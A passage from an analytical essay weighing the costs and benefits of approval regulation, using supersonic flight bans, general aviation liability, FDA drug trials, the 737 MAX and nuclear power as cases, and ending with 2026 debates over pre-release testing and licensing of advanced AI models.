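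Concorde could carry about 100 passengers across the Atlantic but could not cross the Pacific without stopping. It burned three to four times as much fuel per passenger as a 747. It was so loud at takeoff that New York's airport authority kept it out until late 1977. Britain and France spent over £1 billion on development, and only 14 aircraft entered airline service.

The ban may have contributed to that small number, since more routes over land could have brought more orders. Spread over 14 aircraft, £1 billion is about £70 million each, but spread over 100 it would have been £10 million. Still, Concorde could fly at full speed between London and New York, probably the best supersonic route in the world. It did so for more than 25 years, and no manufacturer built a successor even for that route. Concorde's operators had dropped their routes to South America and Asia by 1982, although other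 countries' limits on supersonic flight had affected some of them.

The Soviet Union allowed supersonic passenger flights over land. Its Tupolev Tu-144 carried passengers between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in Kazakhstan, but the state airline stopped after 55 passenger flights. This is weak evidence about what an American airliner could have done, because the Tu-144 was unreliable and expensive to run.

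Sonic booms also disturb people who gain nothing from the flight. Concorde's boom covered a strip about 50 miles wide. At the average population density of the time, about 8 million people would have heard the boom from a flight between New York and Los Angeles. If 100 passengers each saved two and a half hours and valued their time at $200 an hour, the time saved would have been worth $50,000, or about 0.6 cents for each person who heard the boom. Some limit on booms was therefore reasonable, though a flight over desert would have disturbed far fewer people.

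A speed limit was a bad way to limit noise from sonic booms. Like the 90% rule for scrubbers, it gave companies no reward for doing better, since an aircraft with a barely audible boom would still have had to stay below Mach 1.

The rules on airport noise were uncertain too. In 1978 the FAA said it would not certify new supersonic aircraft that exceeded the noise limits for ordinary jets, but it set no standard designed for supersonic aircraft. It proposed one in 1990, withdrew it in 1994 and proposed another in 2020, then turned to work on an international standard. Aerion, an American company, announced $11 billion of orders for a supersonic business jet but closed in 2021 because it could not raise enough money to build it. Clear noise limits and routes over land might have attracted more investors.

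The ban may well have discouraged companies from developing quieter successors to Concorde, though there would be no record of this. It was probably not the main reason Concorde itself failed.

### A noise limit instead of a speed limit

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The agency missed the deadline and published a proposal in July 2026. The proposal would let an aircraft exceed Mach 1 over land if its boom raised the air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom raised it by about 2 pounds per square foot.

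Pilots can meet this limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels at about 660 miles an hour in the cold air where jets cruise and about 760 in the warmer air near the ground. If an aircraft flies between these two speeds, its shock waves bend upwards before they reach the ground. In still air, this works up to about Mach 1.15 (760 / 660 ≈ 1.15), and favourable winds can raise that maximum.

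Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique in February 2025 with a small test aircraft, the XB-1. Its planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at up to Mach 1.7, but would have to slow to between Mach 1.1 and 1.3 to avoid a boom over land, according to the magazine Aerospace America. Cruising from New York to Los Angeles at Mach 1.2 would save about an hour and a quarter compared with an ordinary airliner, while cruising at Mach 1.7 would save more than two hours. The proposal would therefore give passengers over land only part of the benefit of supersonic flight.

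NASA is trying to make the boom itself quieter. Its X-59 test aircraft has a long, thin shape that keeps the shock waves from merging. NASA (2026) expects people on the ground to hear a "thump" of about 75 decibels, on a scale designed for short sounds. Concorde's boom measured about 105 on the same scale, which people would perceive as roughly eight times as loud. The X-59 first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026, according to NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026). By its 25th flight in August it had reached its intended cruising speed of Mach 1.4, but NASA (2026) had yet to measure the thump because another aircraft had followed the X-59 on every flight and its booms drowned out the X-59's sound.

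The FAA's proposed limit would ban thumps stronger than 0.11 pounds per square foot, even if they bothered nobody. The agency chose this figure because measurements showed that it marked the point where Mach cutoff had worked. The FAA still lacks data on what level of boom people would tolerate. NASA plans to survey communities under the X-59's flight path, but the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, does not expect to finish a standard for low-boom aircraft until 2031.

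The ban was still in force in early December 2026. Public comments on the proposal closed on 17 August, and the FAA had not issued a final rule. The FAA's *Supersonic Flight* gives mid-2027 as the target for this rule and a second one, which will set noise limits for takeoff, landing and supersonic cruise. The FAA does not expect a company to apply for a type certificate until the second rule is ready. In March 2026 the House passed a bill that would require the FAA to lift the ban, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July.

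Boom Supersonic won orders from United, American and Japan Airlines before the president ordered the repeal, so the ban had not prevented all investment in supersonic airliners. The company's biggest obstacle may now be the engine, which it is developing itself because it found no existing one that would work. To pay for this, it plans to sell gas turbines based on the same core to AI data centres, and it completed its first core in October 2026, according to Boom Supersonic's *FlyBy* (2026). The company aims to deliver its first airliners in 2029. Forecast International's *Boom Supersonic* (2025) calls the company's schedule speculative and predicts that airlines will wait until the 2030s.

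### The collapse in small aircraft

"General aviation" means civil flying other than by airlines, from training aircraft to business jets. American manufacturers' shipments of general aviation aircraft fell steeply after 1979 and stayed low:

| Year | Aircraft shipped |
|---|---|
| 1978 | 17,811 |
| 1979 | 17,048 |
| 1980 | 11,877 |
| 1982 | 4,266 |
| 1985 | 2,029 |
| 1993 | 964 |
| 1994 | 928 |
| 2000 | About 2,800 |

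Piston-engine aircraft, the kind most private pilots fly, did worst. Manufacturers shipped 14,398 single-engine piston aircraft in 1978, according to Aviation Safety, a magazine for pilots. By 1994 they were shipping only about 500 piston aircraft of any kind a year. AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024) reports that Cessna stopped making piston aircraft in the 1980s and that Piper was bankrupt by 1991.

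The cost of certification cannot explain such a sudden fall. Most aircraft on sale were old designs that already had type certificates, so manufacturers could have kept building them without new certification. The Cessna 172, for example, had been certified since 1955.

Fuel prices and interest rates fit the start of the collapse better. The second oil shock began in 1979, and American banks' standard lending rate passed 20% in late 1980. Shipments fell by 75% between 1979 and 1982. But shipments kept falling after the recession ended in late 1982, so something else must have held them down.

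Manufacturers blamed product liability. A Cessna executive said that unlimited exposure to lawsuits was the only reason the company had closed its single-engine production lines. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. By one set of figures, they rose from $24 million in 1978 to about $210 million in 1985, or from about $1,350 to $103,000 per new aircraft.

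The cost per aircraft rose so much partly because sales had already collapsed. A crash victim could sue a company over an aircraft it had sold decades earlier, but the company could recover the cost only from buyers of new aircraft. Total expenses rose about ninefold while shipments fell to about a ninth, so the cost per new aircraft rose nearly 80-fold. Lawsuits may therefore have turned a severe slump into a lasting one, because higher prices reduced sales and left fewer buyers to share the cost.

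Changes in tax law came too late to have started the decline. In 1986 Congress abolished a tax credit worth up to 10% of the price of business equipment, including aircraft, but shipments had already fallen by nearly 90%.

Competition from used aircraft was a more persistent problem for manufacturers, similar to the "better than the Beatles" problem in drug development. A well-maintained aircraft can fly for decades, and a used Cessna from 1978 did most of what a new one could do. American companies shipped about 95,000 general aviation aircraft from 1974 to 1979, and replacing them at the 1994 shipment rate would have taken a century.

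### The 1994 act as a test

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 stopped most lawsuits against the manufacturer of a small aircraft once the aircraft was more than 18 years old. It applied immediately to nearly all small aircraft built before mid-1976, and by the end of 1997 it also covered those built in the rest of the 1970s boom. If lawsuits over old aircraft had been holding down production, production should have recovered after the Act.

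Small-aircraft manufacturing recovered only partly. Cessna resumed building piston aircraft, as it had promised to do if the act passed. Shipments tripled to about 2,800 in 2000. *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that most indicators of general aviation had been declining before the act and improved after it. The office rated the act the "most significant contributor" to the recovery in manufacturing, according to FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover*.

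Even if the act caused the entire increase, it restored only about a ninth of the production lost since 1978. Part of the increase may have come from the economic boom of the late 1990s, which helped sales of business jets. But some of the damage from lawsuits may have been hard to reverse, because factories had closed and fewer people were learning to fly. The number of active pilots kept falling until 1998.

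The act also made it possible to test whether liability prevents accidents. A change in liability usually affects both how companies design a product and how customers use it. But manufacturers had built each aircraft at least 18 years before its exemption began, so any sudden change in safety at that point had to come mainly from owners and pilots. Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used the age limit to estimate this effect in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*.

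They found that ending the manufacturer's liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%. Owners who could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer apparently took fewer risks. Tabarrok's own summary, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), attributes most of the reduction to people flying less and changing the kind of flying they did. Some of the gain in safety therefore came from people giving up flights they would otherwise have taken.

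Despite this result, liability may still be useful for new aircraft, because their makers can change the design. The result may not apply to products such as medical devices, because a pilot has much more control over the risk of a crash than a patient has over the failure of an implant.

Nelson and Drews found another way liability might have made flying more dangerous. As sales fell, the average aircraft in use got older, which they estimate raised the accident rate by 25 to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to build aircraft at home, and these crash more often. But they attribute a 90% fall in sales to liability. If fuel prices, interest rates and used aircraft caused much of that fall, liability caused only some of the extra accidents.

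### What lighter certification has done

Certification is a better explanation for the shortage of new designs. A company that sells a few hundred aircraft a year must spread the cost of certification over far fewer buyers than a car maker does, so it has good reason to keep selling an old model. Manufacturers argued that simpler rules would help them introduce new and safer products. Congress responded with the Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013, according to AVweb's *GAMA Releases 2013 Year-End Aircraft Shipment and Billing Numbers* (2014).

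The FAA's new rules took effect in 2017 and replaced many detailed design requirements with safety results that manufacturers could achieve in their own way. Worldwide shipments of piston aircraft rose from 1,004 in 2016 (AviationPros, *GAMA Unveils 2016 Year-end Aircraft Shipment and Billings*, 2017) to about 1,770 in 2024.

The new rules probably caused little of this increase, because the best-selling aircraft were still designs certified under the old ones. Flying schools were also buying more aircraft as airlines hired more pilots. A new company could also succeed under the old rules. Cirrus won approval in 1998 for a light aircraft with a parachute that can lower the whole plane to the ground, and became one of the largest makers of piston aircraft.

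An earlier reform suggests that lighter certification alone cannot create demand. In 2004 the FAA let makers of very light two-seat aircraft declare that their planes met industry standards instead of getting a type certificate. Cessna designed the Skycatcher for this category but sold fewer than 200 and dropped it after a few years. The category's weight limit may have been part of the problem, since it excluded aircraft as large as the Cessna 172.

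In July 2025 the FAA extended the simpler approach to heavier aircraft with up to four seats. *Enabling Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) includes this among several recent rules that specify a required result and let companies choose how to achieve it. Manufacturers have been able to use the new certification route only since July 2026, so it is too early to judge from production figures whether it works. Aircraft in this category would compete directly with the certified designs that private pilots buy now, which makes the new rule a better test than the 2004 one.

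### Airliners: safer and cheaper, but no faster

By one estimate, a passenger's risk of dying on an airline flight fell worldwide from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. This 39-fold improvement means the risk halved about every nine years, almost the same rate at which drug approvals per dollar fell under Eroom's law. American airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, until a collision with an army helicopter over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025.

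Regulation caused some of this improvement. After an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in 1974, the FAA required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Congress required collision-warning systems after two aircraft collided over Los Angeles in 1986. But airlines and manufacturers had their own strong reasons to prevent crashes, and more reliable engines and better weather forecasts would have helped under any rules.

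Fuel use has fallen more slowly. The average new airliner in 2019 burned about 40% less fuel than its 1970 counterpart to carry the same load the same distance, an improvement of about 1% a year. Airlines also filled more than four-fifths of their seats in 2019, up from a little over half in 1970. Together, these changes cut fuel use per passenger by about 60%. Congress ended federal control of American fares and routes in 1978 but left safety rules in place, and the resulting competition helped fill the seats.

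These gains show that long-term progress is possible under strict certification. Airliner makers sell enough aircraft to spread the cost of a type certificate. Their customers measure fuel use precisely and will pay for a more economical design.

The FAA also relaxed its rule that airliners with two engines had to stay within 60 minutes of an airport in case one engine failed. As engines became more reliable, the agency extended the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988, and it now allows some aircraft more than five hours. Airlines could then cross oceans with two engines instead of three or four, which saved fuel and maintenance. This is a clear exception to the regulatory ratchet. The FAA could relax the rule partly because thousands of engines were in daily use, so it could measure how often they failed.

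Certification may still have slowed the development of airliners. It favours amending an old design, which also reduces the retraining pilots need. Boeing did this with the 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes. New airliners also take longer to enter service than they once did. The 747 entered service less than four years after its launch in 1966. Boeing launched the 777X, a larger version of the 777, in 2013, and in October 2025 it postponed the first delivery to 2027. Closer FAA scrutiny after the MAX crashes contributed to the delay, but so did problems with the engines and structure.

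Airliners fly no faster than in the 1960s mainly because of drag, and regulation has little to do with it. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so when an aircraft flies at about Mach 0.85, some of that air is already moving faster than sound. Flying much faster creates strong shock waves over the wing, which sharply increase drag. In the range equation, the lift-to-drag ratio (*L*/*D*) then falls faster than speed (*V*) rises, so the aircraft burns more fuel to cover the same distance.

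In 2001 Boeing tested whether airlines would pay for a little more speed by proposing the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown at up to Mach 0.98. Supersonic bans would not have applied to it, and it could have saved about 50 minutes between London and New York. Airlines preferred to use the same new technology to save fuel, so Boeing dropped the project in 2002 and developed the 787, which cruises at Mach 0.85. Convair had a similar experience in the early 1960s, when it built only 37 of its 990, one of the fastest airliners of its day.

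### Drones and air taxis

Newer kinds of aircraft provide a better comparison between countries, because companies can start where regulators are most willing to let them. The American company Zipline began delivering blood by drone in Rwanda in 2016. The FAA did not give it an airline certificate for long-distance deliveries until 2022. In the United States, a company generally needs special permission to fly a drone beyond its operator's sight. The FAA proposed general rules for such flights in August 2025 but had not made them final by mid-2026.

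Rwanda's approach might not suit the United States, because Rwanda has far fewer small aircraft for a drone to hit and its hilly roads make deliveries by air more valuable. But Zipline's early start there shows that the technology worked years before American companies could use it widely.

Electric air taxis, which take off vertically, show a similar gap. In October 2023 China became the first country to issue a type certificate for one, the EHang EH216-S. It carries two passengers without a pilot, but only for about 20 minutes, and early operators planned mainly sightseeing flights. Joby, a leading American company, was still working towards a certificate at the end of 2025. Its aircraft carries a pilot and four passengers much farther, so the two regulators were judging different products.

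The FAA added to the uncertainty in 2022 when it decided to treat air taxis as a special class, two years after Joby had agreed to certify its aircraft mainly under the small-aircraft rules. Money has been at least as big a problem in Europe, where the German air-taxi companies Lilium and Volocopter both filed for insolvency in late 2024, before either had a type certificate. A slow regulator makes such failures more likely, because a company with no sales has to keep raising money until it wins approval.

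## What the rules prevented, and how the two kinds of error can be weighed

When regulation prevents or delays a product, people lose out only if the product would have made them better off. Regulators also kept useless or dangerous products off the market, and any assessment of regulation has to weigh that benefit against the harm caused by delay.

### What large trials catch

FDA's *22 Case Studies* (2017) describes 22 drugs, vaccines and devices that looked promising in Phase 2 trials and then disappointed in larger ones. Fourteen turned out not to work, one was less safe than it had seemed, and seven had both faults.

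One of the seven was torcetrapib, a heart drug on which Pfizer reportedly spent over $800 million. It raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol, as intended. But in a trial of more than 15,000 patients, those who took it were 25% more likely to have a major heart problem and 58% more likely to die than those who took a placebo. Pfizer stopped the trial three years early.

Doctors would probably not have noticed this danger in ordinary practice. Over roughly 18 months, 93 patients on torcetrapib died, compared with 59 in the other group, with about 7,500 patients in each. That is about three extra deaths a year for every 1,000 patients. A doctor with 100 patients on the drug would have seen one extra death every three years or so, among people already at high risk. If a million people had taken it, about 3,000 more of them would have died each year.

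The FDA chose these cases to illustrate the value of large trials, at a time of growing interest in approving products without them. It warns that the cases do not show how often products fail in such trials. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* reports that about half of drugs fail at that stage, and that most of the failed trials are never published in a journal. Companies would have run some of these trials even if the law had not required them, so not every failure was caught because of the rules.

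### Cancer drugs approved early

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit. More than 80% of these approvals are for cancer drugs, whose record shows what happens when the FDA accepts weaker evidence.

Many cancer drugs given accelerated approval are not shown to benefit patients within five years. The ASCO Post's *Fewer than half of accelerated approval drugs demonstrated benefit within 5 years* reports that 43% of the drugs in one study had improved survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial by then. According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), 22% of the 46 approvals in that study were withdrawn, and 15% still had unfinished trials after a median of 6.3 years.

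Drugs that fail can stay on sale for years. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 23 withdrawn approvals based on trials without a control group had lasted five years on average. The FDA approved Zepzelca for previously treated small cell lung cancer in 2020 and withdrew that approval on 30 September 2026, after a trial failed to show longer survival (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

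Even so, early access seems to have helped patients on average. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied about 179,000 people on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, who received such drugs before the FDA made a final decision. About 17% took a drug for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew, and fewer than half took one that extended survival. But the group gained about 76,000 years of life, or an average of five months per patient. Three of the 90 approved uses accounted for 68% of the gain.

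Medicare paid an extra $263,000 for each year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American health economists often consider good value. That figure partly reflects high prices, and the same early approvals would have been better value at a lower price.

*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also arrives at about five months per patient, using medical records instead of trial results. In 15 of 23 approved uses, patients given the drug survived longer than similar patients on other treatments. Most of the team worked for Genentech, which sells some of the drugs. Many of the comparison patients had also started treatment up to five years earlier, when cancer care was worse. The method may therefore overstate the benefit, and it did find some benefit for three of the four uses that later lost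 approval.

The system is weakest after approval. In September 2026, Hilzenrath reported in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that many of the studies the FDA had ordered were behind schedule or overdue. Congress had tried to fix part of this problem in 2022 by letting the FDA require companies to start a confirmatory trial before accelerated approval.

### Vioxx and the limits of testing before sale

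About 5,000 people took the painkiller Vioxx in trials before the FDA approved it, and the agency saw no increase in heart attacks or strokes. Merck, its maker, withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial found that it roughly doubled the risk. David Graham estimated that the drug killed tens of thousands of people.

In that later trial, about 0.8% of patients on a placebo and 1.5% of those on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event each year. A trial would need to follow about 4,600 patients in each group for a year to have a 90% chance of detecting this difference. Requiring such a trial for every new painkiller would delay the safe ones too.

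Better monitoring after approval might have saved many of the same lives with fewer drawbacks. In 2000 a large trial found several times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart, and the FDA did not add a warning to the label until 2002.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which changed how it handled, and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 a faulty reading made it repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air jet until the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia. An Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed in a similar way in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

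Early in the 737 MAX project, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing employees, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing made the MCAS flight-control software much more powerful during development, and later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided how much training airline crews would need. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if Southwest's crews had to train in a simulator.

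Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months in the United States and longer elsewhere. By January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost at more than $18 billion. American agencies value a life saved at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, which would value the lives lost at about $3.5 billion, or about a fifth of Boeing's loss. The prospect of such a large loss had not prevented the crashes. A company's financial interest in safety prevents accidents only if its managers recognise the danger.

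The FAA's own judgement was not much better. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Delegation alone does not fully explain the failure, because American airlines had an excellent safety record during the years when the FAA relied heavily on delegation. The problem was that Boeing's staff judged a new and dangerous feature that the FAA did not fully understand.

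### Nuclear power and the fuels used instead

Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, gas 2.8 and nuclear power 0.03. Air pollution causes most of the deaths from coal and gas. The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, but estimates of Chernobyl's eventual toll vary widely. Even a Chernobyl toll of 60,000 would raise the nuclear rate to only about 0.6.

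A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If a utility burns coal instead, the pollution and accidents kill about 200 people a year at these rates, compared with about 22 if it burns gas.

Safety rules may have helped produce the low nuclear rate, so the rate does not show that they were unnecessary. The Chernobyl reactor had no containment building of the kind Western regulators required, while the containment building at Three Mile Island kept in nearly all the radiation.

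But tighter rules could prevent few additional deaths. Suppose a new rule halves the nuclear death rate from 0.06 to 0.03 but makes reactors more expensive, so utilities replace some of them with coal. The rule does more harm than good if it shifts just one unit of electricity in 800 from nuclear to coal (0.03 / 24.6 ≈ 1/800). With gas, the figure is about one in 90.

Nuclear accidents also do harm besides causing deaths. More than 150,000 people left their homes after Fukushima, and the clean-up will cost well over $100 billion. It is also uncertain how much coal utilities burned because of the American rules, since they would have cancelled many reactors anyway as demand grew more slowly.

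### Does approval create trust?

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2024) defines approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments and a government licence that depends on them. In his earlier work on the FDA, he argues that this combination supports the market as well as blocking bad products, because doctors and patients will try an unfamiliar drug if they trust the agency that approved it.

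Suppose a drug that works is worth $100 to a patient, a useless one is worth nothing, and each costs $40 to supply. If only 30% of drugs work and buyers can't tell which, a drug is worth $30 to them on average. They won't pay $40, so even the good drugs don't sell. If testing raises the share that work to 90%, buyers will pay up to $90, and companies have a reason to develop good drugs.

There is decent evidence that buyers can't tell whether a drug works. After the 1962 law, the FDA and the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the drugs that companies had been selling without proof of effectiveness. By 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, and doctors had been prescribing many of these for years. Peltzman estimated from expert ratings that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the FDA's review included many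 combinations and new versions of old drugs.

The evidence that approval increases demand is weaker. European doctors used new heart stents more as American trials went on, but they were responding to the trials, not to a licence. If proof of effectiveness had greatly increased confidence in new drugs after 1962, the average new drug should have sold better, but its share of sales fell slightly. Americans also spend tens of billions of dollars a year on dietary supplements that need no approval, so a market can survive without it. Supplement makers, however, have more reason to spend on advertising than on trials.

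The Cato Institute essay argues that proof of effectiveness adds little because doctors often prescribe drugs for uses the FDA has not approved. It cites an estimate that such uses account for more than one in five outpatient prescriptions. Some have proved valuable, such as treating bladder cancer with a tuberculosis vaccine. But Radley and colleagues, who found a similar share in 2006, judged that nearly three-quarters of such prescribing had little or no scientific support. The drugs had also passed the FDA's safety review for another use.

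Private certifiers could provide some of the same trust. Williams and Joffe, writing for the free-market Mercatus Center, propose replacing the FDA's monopoly with competing approval bodies. Private laboratories already certify electrical goods successfully, but a faulty toaster is much easier to recognise than a drug that slightly raises the risk of a heart attack.

Medicine has tried private certification, with mixed results. The American Medical Association ran a seal of acceptance for drugs until 1955. After it dropped the programme, its income from drug advertising rose. In Europe, manufacturers choose and pay private companies to certify medical devices. One of these companies repeatedly approved the quality system of the French firm PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. About 300,000 women received PIP implants before French inspectors discovered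 the fraud in 2010. The FDA had found serious manufacturing faults at PIP's factory in 2000.

Lawsuits are another possible substitute. The Cato essay points out that lawsuits over Vioxx nearly put Merck out of business. Merck's main settlement was $4.85 billion, about two years of Vioxx sales. If Graham's estimate of 39,000 to 62,000 deaths is right, the settlement comes to roughly $80,000 to $125,000 per death, far too little to make a company take full account of the risk. Lawsuits do even less to deter companies from selling useless drugs, because a patient who fails to recover can rarely prove that a better drug would have helped. Fourteen of the FDA's 22 cases involved useless drugs.

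### How often should a useless drug pass?

The best standard depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the best standard for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. They compared their results with the usual standard for a single trial, which gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing.

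In simplified form, they choose the trial size and pass mark that minimise

expected harm = ½ × *N* × *c*₁ × *α* + ½ × *N* × *c*₂ × *β* + harm during the trial.

*N* is the number of people with the disease. *α* is the chance that a useless drug passes, and *β* is the chance that a good drug fails. The halves come from assuming that half of all candidates work. *c*₁ is the harm that a useless drug's side effects do to each patient, set at 0.07 on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. *c*₂ is the severity of the disease on the same scale. The last term covers side effects in trial participants and the delay for everyone waiting for a good drug.

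For a given trial size, the best pass mark is

*λ* = *m*/2 − ln(*c*₂/*c*₁)/*m*,

where *m* is the average score of a good drug, and a useless drug scores 0 on average. A larger trial raises *m* and makes good and useless drugs easier to tell apart. If the two errors are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the pass mark lies halfway between the two averages. A more severe disease lowers it.

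Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, about ten times the assumed harm from side effects. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes *m* about 2.83. The pass mark is then 2.83/2 − 2.32/2.83, or about 0.6, and a useless drug would reach it about 28% of the time. For prostate cancer, which is much less severe on average, the best pass mark is 2.25, and a useless drug would reach it 1.2% of the time.

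These figures come from the working-paper version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015). The published version gives 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

| Disease | Americans affected | Severity | Patients in each group | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23,000 | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7 million | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |
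| Pneumonia from respiratory syncytial virus | 15,000 | 0.07 | 1,491 | 4.5% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 32 million | 0.06 | 2,343 | 1.5% |

The last two rows show the effect of prevalence. The two diseases are about equally severe, but one affects 2,000 times as many people. A mistake about a common disease harms more patients, so it is worth running a larger trial, which can be stricter about useless drugs without rejecting many good ones. Above about 200,000 patients, prevalence barely affects the best threshold.

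On these assumptions, the 2.5% threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for five: prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) cites the working paper to support its claim that the FDA is "far too conservative". But for 22 of the 25 diseases, the model's optimal trial has more patients than a standard trial with a 90% chance of detecting the same benefit, because rejecting a good drug does so much harm.

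### Testing the assumptions

The result for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the inputs. The second row of this table is from Montazerhodjat and Lo, and the last three rows are calculated from their formulas with other inputs.

| Assumption for pancreatic cancer | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 27.9% |
| 60% of candidates work, not 50% | 51.2% |
| 27% of candidates work | About 10% |
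| Side effects are twice as harmful | About 13% |
| A good drug relieves a tenth of the disease's harm | About 4% |

A 50% success rate is a reasonable estimate for late-stage drugs in general, but *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* found that only 27% of cancer drugs won approval. Some of the unapproved drugs may have worked, so the share that worked could be higher.

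The last row matters most because the model counts the entire burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting a good drug, which would be right only if the drug were a cure. New drugs for pancreatic cancer have typically extended life by weeks or a few months. With a more realistic benefit, the best threshold is close to the usual 2.5%, but still about 60 times looser than requiring two successful trials, which a useless drug has only a 0.06% chance of passing.

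Another assumption in the model is that companies would test the same drugs whatever the threshold. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) shows why they might not. Suppose a trial costs $100 million and a company could earn $500 million from a drug it knows to be useless. If the drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, the expected revenue is $12.5 million, so the trial is not worth running. If the chance is 27.9%, the expected revenue is about $140 million, which is more than the trial costs. A looser threshold could therefore lead companies to test more useless drugs, which would justify a stricter threshold.

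In practice, the FDA's standards vary by disease. The agency accepts a higher risk of failure for patients with few other options, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *FDA flexibility*, and accelerated approval allows the same through surrogate endpoints. An explicit calculation lets patients and companies see the trade-off and dispute the numbers. The FDA has moved some way towards this with draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which formally combine new results with earlier evidence. *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) welcomes the agency's decision to treat a trial's starting assumptions as information from before the study, not as personal belief.

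### Where the rules look too strict, too lax or unproven

Requiring two pivotal trials looks too strict for deadly diseases without good treatments, even with the less favourable inputs. The case for accepting a 28% chance of false approval is much weaker. For drugs that millions of people with milder conditions will take for years, the usual threshold may be too lax, and trials may be too small to find dangers like those of Vioxx.

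Follow-up after drug approval also looks too lax. Faster confirmatory trials and withdrawals would keep most of the benefit of early access while exposing fewer patients to drugs that don't work. The FAA was too lax with the 737 MAX, both in what it delegated and in letting the aircraft keep flying after the first crash.

For nuclear power, the death rates suggest that rules were too strict wherever they led utilities to burn more coal. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often that happened.

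No one has shown whether the 1962 requirement to prove effectiveness has done more good than harm. Peltzman's estimate of the loss depends on a doubtful forecast, and he probably underestimated how many useless drugs were on sale. But the Cato essay says its authors know of no published study showing that drugs are safer now than in the thalidomide era. A fair test would have to count both the useless drugs that patients avoided and the good ones that companies never developed, and there are no records of the drugs that were never developed.

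## What the evidence implies for licensing advanced AI and other fast-moving technologies

American companies do not need a federal licence to release an AI model. In 2026 the White House considered requiring something close to one, and both supporters and opponents cited the history of drugs and aircraft.

### How the analogy entered policy

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration might require advanced AI models to be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* reports that the president's chief of staff then softened Hassett's remark by promising to empower innovators instead of bureaucrats.

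The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary system. The order tells agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to other trusted partners. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

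The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order lays the foundation for a licensing agency, which would need a test of when a model becomes dangerous.

Amodei wanted to go further, and in his June essay he proposed mandatory testing, modelled on the FAA's, for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Independent testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release, but only because of those dangers.

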